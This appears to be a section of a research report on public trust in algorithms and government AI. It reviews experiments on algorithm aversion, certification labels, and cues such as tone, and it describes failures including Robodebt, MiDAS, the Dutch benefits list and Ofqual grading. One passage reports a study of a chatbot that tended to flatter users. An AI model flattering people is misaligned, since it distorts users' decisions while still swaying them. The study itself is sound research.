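Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

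The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

If the advice is 163 pounds, someone who changes her guess from 143 to 153 has moved halfway towards it, so her weight on advice is 0.5. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for the same advice from people. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how attractive someone would find a potential date (0.38 and 0.26). They also asked 119 researchers, most of them reached through a mailing list for specialists in decision-making, to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

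Expertise reduced the effect. When 70 US national security professionals made forecasts about world events and other questions, they gave little weight to advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate than those of members of the public who received the algorithm's advice. This matters for officials who check an AI tool's output, because they are usually experts too.

### Why the experiments disagree

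The results conflict much less once we account for differences in what participants knew about the algorithm. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had never seen the algorithm perform. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, most participants who had not seen the model perform also chose it, and participants turned away from it only after seeing its errors. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which it did not find.

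Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline passenger task and let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the algorithm, but only 66 percent did when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement.

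The table shows how many people chose an algorithm that they could not adjust.

| Task | What people knew about the algorithm's record | Alternative | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking states by air passengers | Nothing | Another participant | 88% |
| Ranking states by air passengers | Nothing | Themselves | 66% |
| Predicting bicycle rentals | Its average error | Themselves | 51% |
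| Predicting test scores, online | Its average error | Themselves | 47% |
| Predicting test scores, in a laboratory | Its average error | Themselves | 32% |

The comparison between the top two rows is the most reliable, because Logg and colleagues randomly assigned people to those two conditions. The other rows come from different tasks and groups of people, so they only suggest that knowing about an algorithm's errors makes it less popular.

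The type of task may also explain some of the disagreement. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. The evidence comes from four online studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the same researchers explain that consumers expect algorithms to be worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) similarly observe that people happily use algorithms to choose music and find their way but resist them in medical decisions.

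How subjective a task seems depends partly on how someone describes it. Boston University's summary of the paper *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a field study that advertised dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click when the advertisement claimed that data was the best way to choose whom to date. A benefits department could probably win support for a screening tool in the same way, by describing fraud detection as a matter of numbers.

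Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation. Predicting romantic attraction is highly subjective, and Logg and colleagues' participants still preferred the algorithm's advice, though they might have felt differently about an algorithm that chose their own dates.

### Overtrust and undertrust in the same people

Preferring human judgment to an algorithm's is a mistake only if the algorithm is better, which it often is. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average. But an agency can't assume that its own tool is better. The Swiss employment service's model predicted the length of unemployment less well than its caseworkers did, so a caseworker would usually have been right to trust her own guess over the model's.

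In the larger airline passenger experiment, participants predicted how accurate the model's estimates and their own would be, and these predictions can be compared with the actual results.

| | Actual figure | Estimate by people who had seen neither perform | Estimate by people who had seen both perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model ranks perfectly, out of 50 | 6.0 | 30.4 | 15.8 |
| States participants rank perfectly, out of 50 | 2.2 | 16.7 | 8.6 |
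| Model's average error, in ranks | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Participants' average error, in ranks | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

These people trusted the model too much by one measure and too little by another. They greatly overestimated how often it would be exactly right, though practice brought their estimates closer to the truth. They also overestimated its average error, and practice made those estimates less accurate. A newspaper that reported only one of these errors could make the same people look either blindly trusting or irrationally suspicious.

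The first two rows also complicate the claim that people judge algorithms more harshly. People who had seen both the model's performance and their own expected about half as many perfect predictions from the model as people who had seen neither, but they also expected about half as many from themselves. The double standard appears in the estimates of average error, where people who had seen both estimated a larger error for the model but not for themselves.

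Even after practice, the average participant thought the model's errors were smaller than her own. The bonus fell by 15 cents for every rank of error, so she should have expected to earn more by choosing the model. Mistaken beliefs about accuracy therefore don't fully explain why people avoided the model. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. However, participants gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify the choice.

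Some people who rejected the model were also responding sensibly to unlucky practice results. In the admissions experiment, 90 people saw both the model's practice predictions and their own, but the model did better for only 61 of them. The other 29 had no good reason to think it was superior. About a third of these people therefore got misleading evidence from fifteen cases with immediate feedback, and a citizen usually learns far less than that about a benefits department.

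Algorithm appreciation doesn't imply overtrust either. Logg and colleagues gave 671 people advice that came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. To be accurate, a participant should usually give one other person's guess the same weight as her own (0.5) and move almost all the way to the average of 314 guesses (a weight of about 1). Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but they still undertrusted it more, falling short of the accurate weight by 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

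People sometimes make better predictions by disagreeing with an algorithm. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants made better predictions than the model, and 67 of them had seen the model's output. They had apparently corrected some of its errors, but a measure of how closely people follow the model would count those corrections as algorithm aversion.

None of these experiments compared people's reactions to a good algorithm and a bad one. They can show that people relied too little on a particular model, but not whether people would have trusted a worse model less. Testing that would require varying the model's quality, as in Jacovi and colleagues' protocol.

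### Cheating a human or a machine auditor

Citizens rarely choose between an algorithm and their own judgement. When an AI system selects tax returns for audit, the alternative is an official the taxpayer has never met. If the laboratory results carried over, most people would favour the AI system until they heard about its mistakes. But people react to being checked as well as to receiving advice, and their reaction to being checked may have little to do with how accurate they think the check is.

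*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested whether people lie more to a machine than to a person when either can catch them. The researchers asked 170 students in Germany to draw a numbered card in private and report the number. One person in each session won a prize of €15 times the reported number, up to €90. The researchers had put the number 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so they knew that almost anyone who reported more than 2 was lying.

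Only the winner's report went through a check. The chance that the auditor would look at the card was 10 percent for each point of the reported number, so a report of 6 had a 60 percent chance of inspection. If the report was false, a second lottery decided whether to punish it, and larger lies were more likely to lose. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a simple rule:

chance of punishment = (reported number − true number) ÷ 10

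A student who drew a 2 and claimed a 6 therefore had a 40 percent chance of a punishment that cut the prize to €15. On average, a winner would receive €60 for lying (0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15), compared with €30 for telling the truth.

These odds were the same in all four groups. The auditor was a person in two groups and an algorithm in the other two. In each pair, one group knew the rules of the check and the other did not.

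| | Human, known rules | Machine, known rules | Human, secret rules | Machine, secret rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 52% | 51% | 60% | 42% |
| Exaggerated, but by less than the maximum | 35% | 39% | 19% | 11% |
| Claimed a 6 | 13% | 10% | 21% | 47% |

Whether a machine or a person applied the rules made almost no difference when students knew them. When the rules were secret, students who lied to the machine exaggerated by 3.7 points on average, compared with 3.1 for those who lied to a person. The share who lied did not differ significantly between groups. The difference in the size of lies is only just statistically significant and is based on 39 people, so it needs to be tested again with a larger sample.

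Lower expectations of the machine's accuracy probably don't explain the result, because in every group most students said humans were more error-prone. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people feel less ashamed of lying to a machine, and that secret rules make it easier to treat the lie as a gamble. If they are right, cheating would be a poor measure of trust, because a taxpayer could consider an AI auditor highly reliable and still cheat more under it.

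The finding also matters for reliability, because tax agencies often keep their selection rules secret to stop people from working around them. If secrecy combined with automation encourages bigger lies, an agency could replace its human auditors with an equally accurate machine and lose more money. However, the experiment was quite different from a real tax system. Even the students whom the auditor punished went home with a prize, and a person still looked at the cards in the machine groups.

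### Learning from an algorithm at work

People increasingly encounter algorithms outside government, for example when they apply for jobs or loans. A 2023 field experiment tested whether such encounters change what people think of AI in public policy. It took place on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 1,502 American workers completed all three stages.

The workers first said whether they supported using predictive algorithms instead of humans for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing street lights. Most were opposed, especially when the decision involved punishing someone. This contrasts with the 88 percent who preferred an algorithm to another person for ranking states. But people may reject AI decisions even when they assume AI is more accurate, as the Global Dialogues answers on criminal sentencing showed.

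A few days later, the workers learned which of two jobs they had got, one paying $3 in total and the other $1. Some read that an algorithm had judged their suitability, while others read that a named staff member had. The assignment was actually random, and the jobs were the same apart from the pay. A few days after that, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers about AI in public policy again.

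Being managed by an algorithm made no detectable difference to workers' answers about government, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one. Almost three quarters of those assigned by the algorithm correctly remembered this. They were also less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the work than people assigned by a human.

Reading experts' comments about AI changed workers' opinions on some uses of it. Their job was to rate comments that were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Positive comments persuaded even workers who had started out sceptical.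 Opinions on using AI in decisions about parole and other punishments of individuals hardly changed.

The workers had little to learn from, so their responses don't show that people fail to learn from experience. They found out whether the algorithm's decision suited them, not whether it was correct. One decision about a $2 bonus is also very weak evidence about a parole algorithm, so they were arguably right to ignore it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants changed their minds about a model after seeing 10 or 15 of its predictions next to the right answers, which hardly anyone gets from an employer or a government agency.

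A claimant whom a benefits department flags for review is in a similar position to these workers. She may know that her own claim was correct, but not how many other flags were wrong. A similar experiment with real benefits decisions might find a larger effect, because the questions would be closer to what participants had experienced. It would still need to separate reactions to unwelcome decisions from reactions to wrong ones.

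If people learn so little from personal experience, their trust will depend heavily on what others tell them. The comments in the experiment contained only general claims about AI, such as that it can be highly accurate or can discriminate by race, and no error rates for any of the systems in the survey. They still changed people's support for specific government uses several days later. Information can therefore change public opinion about AI-assisted oversight even when it includes nothing about how reliable a particular agency is.

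## Does presentation change trust when reliability stays the same?

To find out how far presentation alone can move trust, researchers can hold reliability fixed and change only what people see, such as an official seal. Most experiments don't do this. Many studies of seals use an imaginary AI system whose error rate is never specified, so participants have to guess how good it is. A seal can reasonably change that guess, since products with seals have often passed some check. Studies of government AI tend to vary descriptions that also change the system itself, for example by mentioning that people have no right to appeal. A few experiments vary presentation and reliability separately, and these are the most useful because they show whether presentation still matters once people have seen how well the system works.

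### Labels on imaginary systems

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels that show an AI system has passed an audit. The labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when more was at stake. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection. Worries about the system's performance, which are the closest to reliability, were harder to address.

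de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, describe three further experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides whom to interview. Some of them also saw a certification label and an explanation of what it meant. Everyone then rated two kinds of trust from 1 to 7. Cognitive trust concerns competence ("MyJob is competent"), and affective trust concerns goodwill and honesty ("MyJob cares about my well-being"). A more detailed version of the label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which an expert group had drawn up for the European Commission.

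| Experiment | Participants | Label | Rise in cognitive trust | Rise in affective trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Study 2 | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Study 2 | 232 | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 |
| Study 3 | 846 | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The effects go in the same direction across the studies but vary in size. The simple label had about twice the effect in Study 2 that it had in Study 1, although both used the same imaginary job application. Both studies recruited people through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young and lived in Germany. Study 3 used a sample chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, so its smaller figures are probably the better guide. It also added low-stakes systems that recommend music or television series, and the label worked about as well for those as for high-stakes systems,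 contrary to what Scharowski and colleagues had found.

Even the figures from Study 3 may overstate what a label adds. All participants read that some AI systems have a certification label, and each unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not received one. This made everyone equally aware that labels exist, as intended, but it also meant that the study compared a system that had passed with one that apparently hadn't. Some of the gap may therefore be a penalty for lacking the label.

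The rise in affective trust is odd, because experts can check whether software meets a standard but can hardly establish that it cares about people. A somewhat warmer opinion is reasonable, since the criteria behind the label include preventing harm. But the label raised affective trust about as much as cognitive trust in two of the three experiments, which suggests that it improved people's general impression of the system as well as their estimate of its competence.

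Study 3 also found that labeling one system can reduce trust in another. Each participant rated two systems. Cognitive trust in an unlabeled system was 0.30 points lower when the other system had a label than when neither did. Participants were also less willing to use the unlabeled system.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result for labels. In this preregistered experiment, seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but they did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Researchers cannot assign trust in an institution at random, so part of this link could come from generally trusting people who rate everything highly.

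Who issued the label may explain some of the disagreement. In Study 3, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts verified the system, which gave them a reason to take the label seriously. The issuer's credibility also came up in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, in which Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed sample labels to 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. One compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

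Fischer and colleagues cite another explanation, which Wischnewski's team drew from earlier theory. Labels may help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy, and do little when people already trust or distrust it strongly. The unlabelled systems in Study 3 scored 3.75 and 4.27 on the two trust scales, close to the midpoint of 4, so a label had plenty of room to help.

Research on seals for online shops has been just as inconsistent. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites a 2016 study that found seals increased trust and a 2008 study that found no effect, perhaps because participants did not know what the seals meant. It also cites survey data in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advice called certifications very important when looking for a financial adviser. People can value certification without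 understanding it. Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study of AI seals wanted verification most, even though they understood the verification seals least.

### Certificates on systems that people then use

A later experiment by Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer varied whether an AI tool had a certificate and how well it performed. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where the project was based, says the certificates raised expectations beyond what certification can guarantee. The main figures appear in *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI with the same title as the paper. The 644 participants used the tool to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified tool trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and intended to be slightly less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87).

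Using the tool largely replaced these first impressions. Afterwards, the tool's reliability was the strongest predictor of trust, and the certificate affected trust only indirectly. When the tool performed badly, people who had seen a certificate felt more let down, which reduced their trust. An unreliable tool therefore lost more trust if it had a certificate, partly because people had trusted it more at first. This does not show that people ended up trusting the certified tool less than an equally unreliable uncertified one.

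The certificate also changed what people did. Among people with an unreliable tool, the certified group followed correct advice more often, which OwnYourAI describes as more appropriate reliance. This is an improvement only if they also rejected wrong advice at least as often as the uncertified group did.

The extra disappointment when a certified product fails can make a seal a more credible signal. Economists usually expect a signal to be credible when it costs bad sellers more than good ones. If customers punish a certified product more heavily for failing, the maker of an unreliable product has less reason to want a certificate, so certificates will tend to end up on good products. But this depends on customers seeing the failures. A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool may find out within weeks. A taxpayer who reads that the benefits department uses a certified model never sees its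 output, so her trust may stay at the level the certificate produced.

Other experiments suggest performance can limit the effect of a cue. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, told participants how well people had labelled the data used to train an AI system. High-quality labelling made the data seem more credible and raised trust in the system, but not when the system showed bias. In a 2019 experiment summarised by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, the effect of a model's stated accuracy on trust could change with the accuracy people then observed.

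Cues can also lower trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with the same chatbot, which tended to flatter them. Some participants saw one of three warnings. A basic notice that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect. More explicit warnings, about flattery or its effects, reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11.

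These changes are small. With a difference of 0.18, there is about a 55 percent chance that a randomly chosen person who saw no warning would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who saw one, compared with 50 percent if the warnings had no effect. People who saw a warning reported slightly less trust in the chatbot but were swayed by it just as much, another case in which stated trust did not match behaviour.

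### Confident tone and long answers

AI systems increasingly give reasons for their conclusions, and those reasons can vary in quality and style. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the two separately. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the tone at random, filling some texts with words like "possibly" and others with words like "definitely".

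Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgements, both from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

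Trust did respond to quality here. It fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, which people usually noticed, but by only 0.37 points when a step was missing, which most people overlooked. The missing steps were important, so trust seems to have depended more on how visible a flaw was than on how much it mattered. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the ordinary output of six AI models. FDA reviewers face the same difficulty noticing omissions in Elsa's summaries.

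Park and colleagues argue that people trust reasoning when they agree with its verdict, whatever its flaws. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82). They also cite the negative correlation between trust and reporting an error (−0.45), but sensible readers would show the same pattern, since noticing an error is a reason to trust the system less. The experiment may even make people look more careful than they are, because everyone had to consider whether there was an error before rating their trust. Someone reading an AI system's explanation at home gets no such prompt.

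A confident tone did not change stated trust, but it made people less likely to report an error. If half of readers would flag a problem in neutral wording, about 38 percent would flag it in confident wording. Some of this drop may come from reluctance to call any confident text wrong, whether or not it contains an error.

Despite this null result, a change in presentation could open a gap between public trust and reliability by lowering reliability. Suppose a fraud model starts writing its reports in a more confident style, and officials miss more of its mistakes. The department's reliability falls, but claimants never see the reports and have no reason to change their opinion.

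Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer answers from language models made people more confident in them, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A long, detailed answer from a human expert may be a fair sign of knowledge, because someone who knows little soon runs out of things to say. A language model can produce three paragraphs as easily as one, whether or not it is right. People may be judging language models by length because doing so works tolerably well with colleagues.

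### How governments describe their AI

Members of the public are more likely to read about a government's AI than to read anything it writes. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a preregistered experiment with about 1,200 people in the UK on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. Participants read short descriptions in which either people or AI provided the service. Some descriptions of AI stressed efficiency, while others drew attention to one of three risks:

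- **Assessability:** officials cannot tell how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency:** the government loses the expertise it would need to go back to human staff.
- **Contestability:** citizens have no clear way to challenge a decision.

Wuttke and colleagues draw the risks from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone delegates a task to an agent they cannot fully watch. Information about efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. Information about the risks sharply reduced both trust and the sense of control in all three policy areas. The researchers warn of "failure by success", in which early gains win support for AI and the public notices the loss of control only later.

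In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson asked 1,460 adults in the United States to evaluate a government that used AI in child welfare or criminal justice. Depending on the version, the system was biased, officials could not see how it reached its recommendations, or it replaced human contact. Bias lowered evaluations of the government by about a third of a standard deviation and opacity by about a quarter, both larger effects than those of the chatbot warnings. These effects appeared among both liberals and conservatives, and among people the system would not affect. Schiff and colleagues report no comparable reaction to the loss of human contact. They had expected its effect to be less clear-cut, because some citizens may prefer a machine to an official who can act arbitrarily.

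Both experiments are better evidence about what people want from government AI than about how easily wording can fool them. When a government describes the same welfare system as fast in one leaflet and impossible to challenge in another, only the presentation differs, and trust may vary with the leaflet. But participants in these experiments had only the description to go on, so for them a version without a right of appeal was a worse system.

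### When a cue is evidence

The same reply applies to seals. If unreliable systems can't get a particular seal, trusting a system more because it has the seal is good reasoning. How much more depends on how often the certifier approves good and bad systems:

odds that a sealed system is reliable = odds before seeing the seal × (share of reliable systems with the seal ÷ share of unreliable systems with it)

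Suppose 70 of 100 screening tools on the market are reliable. The table shows what a seal would mean under three certifiers.

| Certifier | Reliable tools with a seal | Unreliable tools with a seal | Chance that a sealed tool is reliable | Chance that an unsealed tool is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses most unreliable tools | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 90% | 37% |
| Approves tools regardless of quality | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 70% | 70% |
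| Refuses almost nobody and attracts mainly weak applicants | 28 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 54% | 88% |

With the strict certifier, the seal is an informative cue, and people should trust a tool more for having it. When approval has nothing to do with quality, the seal is an empty cue, because it doesn't change the odds that the tool is good. With the certifier that attracts weak applicants, people should trust a tool less for having the seal.

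That last case has happened with online trust seals. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Issuers did little to verify applicants, and untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal. Visitors who trusted the seal were reasoning sensibly from a false assumption about how strict TRUSTe was.

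In the label experiments, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that experts had checked the system, and a person who believes this ought to trust it more. The results show that a lax certifier could raise trust in a bad system, since participants had no means of checking the experts' work, but they don't show that people are gullible. Trusting a bad system for this reason would be justified but inaccurate, in the terms of Schlicker and colleagues.

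Once a cue's information is taken into account, the experiments look like this:

| Cue | Source | Effect on stated trust | Varied performance or quality separately? | Information about reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the system | de Almeida and colleagues | Higher | No | Some, if the certifier is strict |
| Label on a different system | de Almeida and colleagues | Slightly lower | No | Hardly any |
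| Seal | Wischnewski and colleagues | Generally none | No | Some, if the issuer is strict |
| Certificate, then use | OwnYourAI | Higher at first | Yes | None in the experiment |
| Well-labelled training data | Chen and Sundar | Higher, unless the system showed bias | Yes | Some |
| Confident tone | Park and colleagues | None | Yes | None in the experiment |
| Efficiency | Wuttke and colleagues | Higher | No | Some, if it means fewer errors |
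| Bias or opacity | Schiff and colleagues | Lower | No | Some, and a proper ground for distrust anyway |

The penalty for an unlabelled system is one of the harder results to defend as good reasoning. Although a missing label can be informative, as the 37 percent under the strict certifier shows, everyone in Study 3 already knew that labels existed and that the second system lacked one. The groups differed only in whether another system had a label, which is almost no evidence about the system they were rating.

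Outside the laboratory, a tool may also lack a label simply because certification is new. If only one tool in ten had applied to the strict certifier, an unlabelled tool would still have a 69 percent chance of being reliable, barely below the original 70. De Almeida and colleagues warn that slow or biased certification would worsen the penalty for unlabelled systems. A small agency with an accurate tool and no money for an audit could lose public trust just because a larger agency had paid for certification.

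The objection doesn't undermine the effect of answer length either, because the longer answers were no more accurate. Nor does it undermine the finding on confident tone, although that finding concerns scrutiny, not stated trust. It is less clear whether the objection applies to the extra trust that people gave to the detailed label in *Beyond Black Boxes*. Compared with the simple label, the list of seven requirements added 0.55 points of cognitive trust and 0.41 of affective trust. The list included useful information about what the experts were supposed to check, but not how strictly they checked it or how many systems failed.

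Efficiency is harder to classify because it can mean different things. Wuttke and colleagues list both shorter processing times and fewer administrative errors among the possible benefits of government AI. Fewer errors would be an excellent reason for trust, but speed alone is a poor one because an office can process claims faster by checking them less. A claimant waiting for money may still reasonably care more about speed than accuracy, but then her trust concerns a different part of the department's job.

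Fairness and transparency are part of trustworthiness, so they are proper grounds for trust even if they don't predict error rates. A right of appeal makes a system fairer and also more reliable, because some mistakes get corrected. If a department wrongly penalises 500 people, 40 percent of them appeal and nine in ten of those appeals succeed, the department corrects 180 mistakes and leaves 320. Citizens who trust a system less after learning that they can't challenge it have therefore learned something about its reliability, even if they haven't seen an error rate.

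The value of a seal depends on the certifier. In *AI Certification*, Cihon and colleagues warn that a certification programme fails if the practice behind the symbol is missing. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, reports that Connecticut's governor signed a law in June creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against safety and governance objectives set by the state. If those organisations approve nearly every applicant, the public will learn very little from their official-looking approval.

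Researchers could test whether people's trust in a seal depends on how selective the certifier is. They would show two groups the same seal on the same system. One group would read that the certifier rejects most of the unreliable systems it examines, and the other that it approves almost every system. If people treat the seal as evidence of reliability, the first group would trust the system more. If trust rose equally in both groups, people would be responding to the seal itself.

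## What happened to trust when automated government systems failed?

Real failures are a tougher test of public trust than experiments on seals, because people can lose their homes or university places. If trust tracks reliability, it should fall when a government system goes wrong, or at least when people find out. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that fraud-detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people around the world. Four failures have left enough evidence to examine: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set grades in 2020. Much of this software was far simpler than current AI systems, and some of it did little more than arithmetic.

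### Averaged income in Australia and Michigan

The government used Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The system compared the earnings claimants reported every fortnight with their tax records. These records usually showed only a yearly total, so it spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system applies that average to every fortnight, so it records A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. If she can't find old payslips to prove otherwise, she gets a bill.

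A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging did not fit the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and later agreed to refund the debts. The judge who approved a class action settlement called the affair a "shameful chapter" in the running of Australian social security.

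Robodebt's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Legally, every debt based only on income averaging was invalid. Some of the people billed had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, which ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology. Truthout's *AI Algorithms Intended to Catch Welfare Fraud Are Punishing the Poor Instead* explains that MiDAS looked for conflicts between a claimant's information and other records but did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. The agency also averaged wages over a quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits could appear to have worked throughout. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*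 (2017) attributes 72 percent of the reversals in one large batch of cases to this practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December that the state had re-examined some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraud and found the system wrong 93 percent of the time, which is the best-known figure about the system. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying counts of 20,965 cases that were not fraud out of 22,427 reviewed.

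The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished a fuller review in August 2017, covering fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

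The first review had covered only part of the computer's decisions, and that part apparently had a higher error rate than the rest. If the first review's findings stood, about 74 percent of the computer-only cases reviewed later were reversed. Journalists who still quote 93 percent overstate the error rate, but the overall figure of 85 percent still reflects badly on the system.

In most of these reversals, the agency says, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so the reversals don't mean that 85 percent of the accused had been paid correctly. MiDAS may have been quite good at finding overpayments but very bad at identifying which ones were fraud. The distinction mattered a great deal to the accused because Michigan's penalties for fraud were the highest in the country, according to the official in charge of the review.

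Staff involvement did not make the findings reliable either. The agency reversed 44 percent of the cases that an investigator had handled, about half the rate for cases the computer handled alone. But the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so those cases may have been stronger to begin with.

Appeals were a very poor guide to how often MiDAS was wrong. They resolved only 4,955 fraud findings, about 7 percent of the total. About 70 percent of the remaining findings turned out to be unsound, so an official would have been badly mistaken to assume that those claimants had accepted them.

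### The Dutch monitoring list

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, wrongly accused thousands of families. As this came to light, investigators found several faults in how the authority used data. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, analyses three of these faults with methods that engineers use to study accidents.

One problem was a feedback loop. The authority kept a list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any signal connected with someone on the list and passed it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test the models. Being on the list therefore led to more checks, which made a finding of fraud more likely, whether or not it was correct. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

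The loop also worsened the selective labels problem, because a model trained and tested on the same kind of suspect list can score well just by reproducing earlier suspicions.

Staff at the national debt collection centre also misunderstood a tick box. A mark called "1x1" meant that a case needed further assessment, but staff believed it meant proven fraud and treated the people marked as having no right to a personal payment plan. Even a perfectly accurate warning would have harmed innocent people, because staff treated it as proof of fraud. Enbergs and colleagues also found that several divisions could enter and change risk signals under different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal or acted on it.

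The experiment with Dutch civil servants suggests that the scandal made officials more wary of algorithms, but it measured whether officials followed advice, not whether the public trusted the tax authority.

### Grades without exams

In England, the overseer that failed was Ofqual, the regulator of school qualifications. These include GCSEs, which most students take at 16, and A levels, which many use to get into university. After the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved. Ofqual's algorithm then adjusted these estimates, partly to fit each school's past results, and lowered about 39 percent of A level grades. Four days after students received their results, the government let them keep their teachers' estimates where these were higher.

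Teachers may overestimate their own students, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Nobody can know what a particular student would have scored, because the exam never took place. Researchers can run such an algorithm on earlier years and compare its grades with real results, but this shows how it performs for typical students at typical schools. An unusually good student at a school with a poor record can take little reassurance from that, and such students became the best-known victims of the system.

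### How the failures came to light

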